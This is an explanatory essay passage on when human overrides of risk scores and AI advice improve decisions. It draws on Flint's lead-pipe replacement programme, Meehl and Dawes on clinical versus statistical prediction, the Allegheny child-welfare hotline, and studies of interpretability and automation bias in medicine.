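Webb and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of each replacement at a hit rate r, assuming $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds a safe pipe:

Cost = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

The cost is about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The $22,000 figure is too high for the early months of 2018, when AECOM was still using the cheaper hydrovac. The delay was arguably worse than the expense, because thousands of households kept drinking water from hazardous lines while crews dug up copper elsewhere.

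### Disputing the estimate or pursuing another aim

A person who overrides a ranking may think the estimate is wrong, or may accept it and want something else. Flint's decision to dig in every ward was the second kind of override. Nobody claimed to know that the outer wards had more lead than the model predicted. The hit rate can't be used to judge whether such a decision was right, but it can be used to estimate how many more hazardous lines the decision left in the ground. From January to August 2018, according to Route Fifty, crews found hazardous lines in 96% of digs in the Fifth Ward and 4% in the Second. At those rates, moving 100 digs from the Fifth Ward to the Second left about 92 more hazardous lines in the ground, as long as the Fifth Ward still had homes to check.

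Almost 9,000 households learned in 2018 that they had copper pipes, and that reassurance mattered a good deal in a city whose officials had let lead into the water. But the programme failed as an attempt at equal treatment. Crews dug 1,220 times in the Second Ward and only 163 times in the Fifth, which the model predicted had the most lead left. A wish to do some work everywhere does not explain that difference. Equal treatment could also mean that people in equal danger wait equally long, and following the ranking would have been fairer by that standard.

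In 2020 the city disputed the estimate itself, which, unlike a dispute about fairness, could be settled by digging. It refused to dig at almost all of the 180 homes in two neighborhoods, University Park and Smith Village, arguing that the lines had to be copper because developers had built the homes in the 1990s or later. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them. The evidence was mixed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). Three of eight earlier digs in the two neighborhoods had found hazardous lines, but only two of 100 digs had found them at homes elsewhere that the records dated to 2000 or later. The city's doubts were reasonable, particularly since the model had overestimated the danger in other low-risk areas.

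### Who could change the order

Flint was already under a legal settlement when it dropped the model. A group of pastors, a resident, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had sued over the water, and in March 2017 the city agreed to find and replace the lines with state money. The settlement required at least 6,000 excavations in 2017. Excavations counted toward that target whether or not crews found lead, and in late 2018 the mayor was still citing the number of excavations as progress. The plaintiffs objected in NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents* that only the number of lead pipes removed mattered. The state said it would suspend payments because of how the city had managed the programme.

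The parties amended the settlement in early 2019. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the new terms required the city to finish a list of up to 5,200 addresses from the model before digging anywhere else, with limited exceptions. The final list had about 4,000 addresses. The mayor and the contractor could no longer reorder the work for their own reasons, since the list was now part of a court order. When the pandemic delayed the work, the parties agreed on a new deadline and the court approved it.

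The city also had to report its progress and spending every month, and the results of the excavations were public. Outsiders could therefore count the digs that were not on the list, although a count doesn't show the reason for each one. If BlueConduit's figures all cover the same digs, about 45% of those in 2019 were at addresses not on the list, a large share for "limited exceptions". Some may predate the court's March order. But the court found that from December 2019 until August 2020 the city had reported nothing about its efforts to get residents' permission.

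Judge David Lawson ordered the city to dig in the two neighborhoods because the settlement promised an excavation at every eligible home unless the resident declined, not because he considered the model's prediction of 48 hazardous lines reliable. The likelihood of finding lead, he wrote, "addresses only the question of priority", so the city could use it to delay digging at a home, but not to exclude the home.

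This was a good answer to the complaint about the neighbor's house, because every household would get a dig, just as every manhole in New York gets an inspection. The model would determine only how long each household waited. This was expensive, since crews ended up digging at 18,950 addresses where they found copper. But a city relying on the model alone would have had to tell residents their pipes were safe without checking, and the model did miss some hazardous lines.

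Flint's pipe replacements were later delayed despite the ranking. According to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, the plaintiffs returned to court six times, and in March 2024 the judge held the city in contempt for missing deadlines. The state then took over, and the required replacements were complete in June 2025. In July 2026 about 30 lines still needed an inspection, mainly because crews lacked the owners' permission, according to Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026). At the end of July, crews inspected the last line and shut off the water at the last property whose owner had refused.

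## When does departing from a score improve the decision?

Psychologists were arguing about overrides decades before Flint ranked its pipes. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with formulas as ways to make predictions from facts about a person. He found about 20 studies comparing the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Critics called the comparison artificial. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of his work, Meehl argued convincingly that the problem was real, because a clinician who disagrees with the formula can follow only one of the two predictions.

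Meehl also described the best-known exception. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the records, but a broken leg keeps almost anyone at home.

### Experts and formulas with the same facts

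Later research supported Meehl's conclusion, though the formula's advantage is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

A crude formula can predict better than experts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave an example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) from the University of Oregon, where professors rated graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Giving the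 three measures equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48.

The committee's figure is weak evidence by itself. It comes from only 23 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. It also covers only students the committee admitted. If the committee was good at spotting hopeless applicants, the figure doesn't reflect that, because nobody rated the people the committee rejected.

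Dawes gives a better example from medicine, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They noted features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had noted did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

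Researchers can build a formula that copies an expert by fitting it to her past judgments instead of to outcomes. The copy usually predicts better than she does, probably because it applies her usual rule every time, while she is swayed by the order of cases, a vivid detail or a bad morning. In one study, the copies outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their copies did (74% correct, compared with 72%), but a reanalysis reversed that result. So an expert's departures from her own usual rule are mostly noise.

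Dawes could find no study in which clinicians beat a formula when both used the same facts. Clinicians in those comparisons had no additional fact that could justify departing from the formula. The results are therefore a good reason not to reweigh what a score already contains, but a much weaker reason to ignore a fact it lacks.

### Adding an outside finding to a score

For an override to help, the person must know something that predicts the event even among cases with the same score, and she must give it the right weight. Take a patient with 2 points on the seizure score, which means a risk of 26.9%, or odds of 0.368. The doctor notices something that the score leaves out. Among patients with 2 points, this finding is three times as common in those who go on to have a seizure as in those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, she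 should multiply the odds by three:

odds = 0.368 × 3 = 1.10

risk = 1.10 / (1 + 1.10) = 52%

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with 2 points, about 269 will have a seizure and 731 won't. If the finding appears in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, about 81 patients with the finding will have a seizure and 73 won't. A little over half of the patients with the finding will therefore have a seizure.

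But the score may already capture part of the finding, and a doctor who still triples the odds would count that part twice. Suppose the finding usually accompanies discharges on one side of the brain, which earn a point. It might then triple the odds among patients in general but multiply them by only 1.5 among patients with the same score. The odds would become 0.55 and the risk 36%.

| Points | Risk from the score | After a finding worth a factor of 1.5 | After a finding worth a factor of 3 |
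|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 7% | 13% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 60% | 75% |

Whether double counting does any harm depends on the threshold for acting. A doctor who double counts and treats at a risk of 50% would wrongly treat the patient with 2 points, whose real risk is 36%. If she treated at 25%, she would treat this patient anyway.

The right factor for adjusting a score is hard to know. Experience and textbooks tend to give the factor for patients in general, but finding the smaller factor for patients with the same score requires data on those patients. A doctor who can see how a score is calculated can at least check whether it already includes some of the information behind the adjustment.

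If the evidence were a broken leg, she would hardly need to worry about this. A 90% chance that the professor will attend is odds of 9 to 1, and the evidence has to divide those odds by nearly 900 to bring the chance down to 1%. If it divided them by only 300, the chance would be about 3%, and the professor would still be very unlikely to attend. Few clinical findings are nearly that strong. The danger is that a doctor treats a finding that changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 as if it were a broken leg.

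*Report 6873* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, summarizes a recent hospital case from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reportedly prompted staff to start giving intravenous fluids to a patient on dialysis, and a clinician intervened. Failing kidneys can't clear extra fluid, so the usual treatment could have been dangerous. This case differs from the broken-leg example because kidney failure doesn't make sepsis less likely. The alert may have been right about the risk, but the clinician knew that the standard response didn't suit this patient. She could make that kind of correction without revising the estimate, so the evidence that formulas beat clinicians doesn't count against it. This is one anecdote, though, and an override that harms a patient is much less likely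 to become a news story.

Doctors can also give a score too little weight. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform a doctor only if it sometimes disagrees with her, and they argue that doctors don't know how to use a prediction that conflicts with their own view. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors gave an AI too much weight, trusting its classifications of patients over their own evidence.

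### Overrides at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best field evidence on overrides exists because of a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline. Staff there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each one, which sends a social worker to visit the family. The score, which runs from 1 to 20, uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to have to live away from home, or to be the subject of another call. If the estimate for living away from home is 18 or higher, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker can dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

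After the launch, faulty database queries gave the model zeros in place of some facts about the families. Using data on 11,802 calls, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

The workers used the score but did not follow it automatically. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the share for all calls stayed at about 45%.

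| Calls after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Calls with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers corrected part of the error, and were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still sent a social worker to more than half of the mislabeled families, though some of them may have deserved a visit anyway, since a caller can report things that no record contains.

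This is encouraging, but it does not establish that people improve on a model that works. Workers could look up the correct records, so a sound score would have included much of what they knew beyond the faulty one. They also didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because a worker who decides mainly from the call and the files will screen in an alarming case whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in calls that deserved the mandatory label at much the same rate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Workers who rely so little on the score are protected from its mistakes, but they also get little benefit from it when it is right.

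The staff had also learned to read the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with a score in front of them would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

Judges seem to be less reliable at this, according to other research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. In Maryland, where clerical errors had made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient for violent offenses. In Kentucky, judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. People who are free to override a score can act on prejudice as well as knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in how Allegheny's workers treated the highest-risk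 calls.

There is less evidence from hospitals, and it is less favorable. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied whether hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients on the wards, agreed with AI alerts about a high risk of death. The doctors' judgment did not meaningfully improve the predictions. Its effect was comparable to raising the alert threshold to 50%, although the doctors identified more of the patients who later died. The study is a preprint, and the alerts concerned patients already at high risk, among whom it is harder to predict who will die.

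### Why overrides are hard to grade

Most overrides are harder to check than a prediction about a pipe in Flint, because either nobody observes the outcome or the decision changes it.

In Allegheny, the social worker who visits the family decides whether to open a case, which provides a partial check on the decision to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low, more than half of the investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. The workers' extra investigations therefore seem to have been justified, although opening a case is another human judgment and doesn't prove danger.

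Nobody visits the family when a worker dismisses a call, so the county has no such check on dismissals. For example, workers might investigate 66 of 100 high-scoring calls and find that 30 of those lead to a case. If three of the 34 dismissed calls would also have led to a case, the workers chose well. If 25 would have, the county would have done better to pick 66 calls at random. The county's records would be the same in both situations. Utilities have this problem too, because they don't find defects in manholes that nobody inspects.

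Treatment also makes overrides hard to judge, because it can prevent the event that would have shown the override was right. Suppose a doctor overrides low seizure scores and gives 100 patients antiseizure drugs, and ten of them have a seizure anyway. If 30 would have had one without the drugs, the treatment prevented 20 seizures, but if only ten would have, it prevented none. A careless auditor would count the 90 patients without a seizure as needless overrides in both cases. Similarly, a planner who moves a manhole up the list and sends a crew to repair it may never learn whether it would have caught fire.

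An outcome can also make a decision look better than it was. Saleska and colleagues report that when doctors agreed with an alert, patients were much more likely to be referred to palliative care or have their resuscitation instructions changed. If a patient decides against resuscitation after a conversation about these choices and then dies, the death counts as evidence that the doctor judged the risk correctly, even though the conversation may have affected when the patient died.

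### A risk that assumes treatment

The score itself has the same problem, because it comes from the records of patients whom doctors were treating. If treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, the stated risk is an average:

stated risk = (share treated × risk with treatment) + (share untreated × risk without treatment)

For example, if 90% of similar patients receive a treatment, and the risk is 5% with it and 40% without it, the stated risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. A doctor who takes 8.5% as a reason to withhold the treatment would expose her patient to a risk of 40%. Hospitals could have made this mistake with pneumonia patients who had asthma. A planner could make the same mistake by canceling inspections of a manhole that ranks low only because crews keep repairing it.

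One proposal is to display the treatments assumed in a risk estimate. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on 18,335 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The network uses data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict the patient's risk of death and chance of receiving each of 13 treatments.

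Two men in their early eighties had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had a very low predicted risk of death. One was likely to need diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The other had a much higher chance of needing a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure, and his stay was indeed more complicated. A doctor who saw only the risk of death might have planned the same care for both.

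The forecasts are better for some treatments than for others, with AUCs from 0.63 for mechanical ventilation to 0.96 for drugs that paralyze the muscles. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested the display with clinicians. Even with better forecasts, the display would show a doctor which treatments patients like hers usually receive, but not what would happen to her patient without them.

### Designs that can grade an override

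The simplest remedy for missing outcomes is to check a random sample of the cases that people would otherwise leave alone. If a county visited 100 of 1,000 dismissed calls, chosen at random, and found nine that needed a case, it could estimate that its workers had missed about 90, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 160. Flint's inspections of randomly chosen homes provided this kind of information about pipes. Random checks can do more harm in child welfare, because an unnecessary visit can frighten a family.

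A random check can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so a hospital that wants to learn this has to randomize the decision. When the doctor and the score disagree and both options are medically acceptable, the hospital could follow the doctor in a random half of cases and the score in the other half, then compare outcomes. It can ignore the cases where they agree, since those patients would get the same care either way. By a standard calculation, about 200 disagreements in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 10%. If doctors override one score in ten, the hospital would need about 4,000 patients to get 400 disagreements.

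No hospital could ethically include clear broken-leg cases in such a trial. The trial would therefore test only the doubtful overrides, which are the ones that need testing. For similar reasons, De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to show hotline workers wrong scores on purpose, which is why the accidental fault was so useful.

When a trial isn't allowed, researchers can sometimes compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose calls go to whichever worker is free, so that everyone gets a similar mix. One worker investigates 40 of every 100 calls, and 16 lead to a case. Her colleague investigates 50 of every 100, and 17 lead to a case. The ten extra investigations produced one extra case, so the calls they differed on were mostly not worth investigating. This reasoning fails if the workers look for different things, because the colleague may then be skipping some calls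 that the first worker would have investigated.

All of these methods depend on records made at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the faulty scores afterward and could study them only because the county had kept the scores its workers saw. Their analysis does not include the workers' reasons for each override, so it can't separate workers who found the correct history in the files from those who responded to something the caller said. Once the county fixed the fault, the score would reflect the correct history but still not what the caller said.

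## Does a readable model help people catch its mistakes?

In arguing for interpretable models, Rudin assumes that people who can follow a model's workings are more likely to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers can test this by including cases where they know the model's advice is wrong and varying how much of the model people see. Many studies instead measure whether people understand the model well enough to predict its output for a new case, or whether they trust it, meaning that they feel confident in its output or tend to follow it. Someone who understands and trusts a model can still make the wrong decision when the model is wrong.

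Studies of medical imaging often leave that last question untested. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates a trial with 118 participants the most rigorous it found. In that trial, counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, scored higher than the alternatives on understanding, trust and satisfaction. None of the 20 studies in another 2026 review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or decided differently because of it.

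### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added up weighted facts about each apartment, much as 2HELPS2B adds up points. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's estimate. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight facts. Both versions gave the same estimate for nearly every apartment, and all participants saw all eight facts, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

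In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference did not reappear in the second experiment. They did not follow the model's estimates any more closely, though doing so would have improved their own, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

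The last apartment the researchers showed had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two extra bathrooms raised the estimate by $700,000, almost as much as the apartment's entire 726 square feet. People who could see these weights corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices a tenth as large. The effect is small, about 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the test statistics, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if readable models helped people catch mistakes.

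Another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price to compare the estimates with. People without a model estimated that price most accurately. People with a model did worse, and those who could see its weights did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. The design may also have contributed. Participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and those who knew the weights guessed well, so they started from a number far too high. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected less, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights had the most to read and made the largest errors, even on ordinary apartments.

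The participants were laypeople using a model they had not seen before. A neurologist who knows a score's six items by heart has much less to take in, and she is trained to notice an unusual patient. The experiments are better evidence about unfamiliar models than about a score that a doctor uses every week.

### Biased advice with heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Each saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also got an explanation in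 the form of a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age but irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

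| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate AI with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the heatmap, clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 points they lost to the biased AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Without heatmaps, accurate advice improved clinicians' performance by 2.9 points, while biased advice reduced it by 11.3. If an AI were accurate for most patients but biased for one group, clinicians without heatmaps would therefore do worse than with no AI once that group made up more than about 20% of their patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

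Rudin could fairly reply that a heatmap is a post-hoc explanation of a black box, which she tells hospitals to avoid. The result supports her criticism of such explanations, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would have caught the bias in a model that listed "aged 80 or over" among its items. Catching it there seems likely to be easier than reading bone density off a heatmap, though the apartment buyers' trouble with bathrooms is a reason to test it.

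### Comparing one EEG with another

Barnett, Guo and colleagues, including Rudin, built an interpretable model for reading EEGs and tested it on people in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022). The model is a neural network that compares a 50-second recording with 45 stored examples. Each example adds to or subtracts from the score for each of six categories, such as a seizure or discharges on one side of the brain, in proportion to how similar it is to the recording. The user can look at the closest example and judge the resemblance herself. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and the user can't see how much weight it gives to, say, the height of the waves. It was slightly more accurate than the black-box model it was developed from, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.89.

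Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's predictions and a matching example and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without this help and 71% with it, and all eight improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

That is a much larger gain than clinicians got in Jabbour's study, but Barnett and colleagues compared their AI only with no AI, not with a black box. It is therefore unclear how much of the 24-point gain came from the examples and how much from seeing a good prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants also did much better with a model than without one, whether or not they could read it. Practice may have added a little to the gain in the EEG study. The five participants who worked without the AI first gained 27 points on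 average, while the three who started with it gained 20.

The EEG readers also had more room to improve than the hospital clinicians, who started at 73%. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, which leaves out the ambiguous ones where a doctor would most need to question the model. They don't report separate results for the recordings that the model got wrong, so we can't tell from the study whether the examples helped anyone catch a mistake.

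Examples may still be better explanations than weights or heatmaps. A reader can compare a matching EEG with the patient's recording, whereas a heatmap describes the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier tests by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people from tables or short biographies. Examples were the only explanations that improved overall performance in either test.

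### When people with AI beat both

A person who improves with a model's help may still do worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

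The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better in tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

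Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The hotel reviews show how hard this is for people who aren't good at the task. If a person and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 48% of reviews, and the AI will be right in 69% of those disagreements. A person who overrides the AI at random in those cases will usually be wrong. To improve on the AI, she has to pick out cases from the other 31%, with judgment barely better than chance.

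This is a serious problem for advisory scores, because organizations usually adopt them to predict better than their staff do. But in most of the experiments, people had no information that the model lacked, and such information is the best reason to override a score. A hospital also can't always tell in advance whether the doctor or the model is better for its own patients. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that the AI handles only the parts it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rely on.

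### How much harm wrong advice does

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarizes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

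| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation with only 20 residents, also found that more training protected against misleading risk estimates in breast imaging.

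The harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In a randomized trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 32 readings, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, and in 12 of those they had adopted its error. Even inexperienced readers who lose 60 points of accuracy when the suggestion is wrong, as in the mammography study, would lose only 1.4 points overall at that error rate. This is a reason to make the model more accurate before trying to make people more vigilant. That reason is weaker if the errors all fall on one kind of patient, as they did with Jabbour's biased models.

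### What has held up since 2025

Recent trials with doctors have mostly found again that an explanation adds little to the advice itself. The 2026 review of explanations in medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heatmap. The last increase was too small to rule out chance.

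The best counterexample comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found in 2024 that explanations meant to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning did not improve accuracy over plain AI advice. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a small gain in accuracy among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%; 34 improved and 20 got worse. Explanations that resemble a specialist's own reasoning may help somewhat, but these two results are not strong evidence that they do.

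Limited evidence also suggests that explanations can make people doubt wrong advice. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of software that recognizes genetic syndromes from faces, users' confidence fell further after a wrong prediction if they also saw an explanation. The uncertainty was large, and people who become less confident may still not correct their answer.

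In other studies, explanations raised people's confidence or reliance on the AI without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, although they had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation raised only their confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people rely on the AI more overall but no more accurately, and fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

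### Doctors with language-model assistants

Language models can give a doctor a full diagnosis with reasons, not just a risk score. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later randomized trials in which doctors did improve with AI, but doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Vaccaro's finding therefore seems to hold for language models too.

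*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. The published counts show that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting it.

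The citations had opposite effects depending on whether CORA was right.

| | Doctor found no supporting citation | Doctor found a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Reading the sources did help doctors reject wrong answers that had no visible support. It did not help when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, and 15 of 23 right answers were lost that way. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in its sources.

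Wrong answers with convincing reasons were also a problem in the heatmap study, but here doctors could at least check the evidence. Letting physicians see how an AI reaches its answer may also help. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians less often trusted wrong outputs or distrusted right ones with a system that showed its use of tools than with one that only reasoned in words. They still made both errors with both systems.

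### Changing how people see the advice

One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment did this with 1,000 new participants, who priced all 12 apartments before they learned that a model existed. They then saw its estimates and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved with the weight of advice:

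weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees the model's $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has given the model a weight of 0.5. People gave the readable two-fact model and the eight-fact black box about the same weight. This time, people who could see how the model weighted each fact were no worse at correcting its big mistakes. They had already looked at each apartment without distraction and had their own price as a reminder.

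A first judgment can lose its independence as people get used to a model. In a pilot version, participants priced one apartment, saw the model's estimate, and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-fact model's weights soon began giving first estimates close to the model's, apparently because they had absorbed its rule. A doctor who has added up 2HELPS2B points for years may do the same. Recording an answer first is also only a partial remedy. Chanda's doctors did so and still gave up many right answers, and they kept their own wrong answer in 36% of the cases where CORA had the right one.

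The main drawback is the extra time, since the person has to make an unaided decision in every case. Barnett's users took an average of 25 seconds per recording without AI and 32 seconds with it. Doing both could take almost a minute, though the second look would probably be quicker. A maintenance planner can easily spend that long on a doubtful manhole, but a dispatcher in a storm may not have time. People may well accept the extra step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite earlier research that found people more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its predictions, but their own experiments did not measure whether anyone would keep using such a system by choice.

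A quicker option is to hide the details until the user asks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed this for a model's weights, so that the weights don't distract people from the case, but did not test it. A hospital could also hide the advice itself until the doctor asks for it. This would take almost no time when the doctor feels sure, and would probably annoy her less. The weakness is that a doctor who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. In Chanda's study, 29% of the doctors' first answers were wrong.

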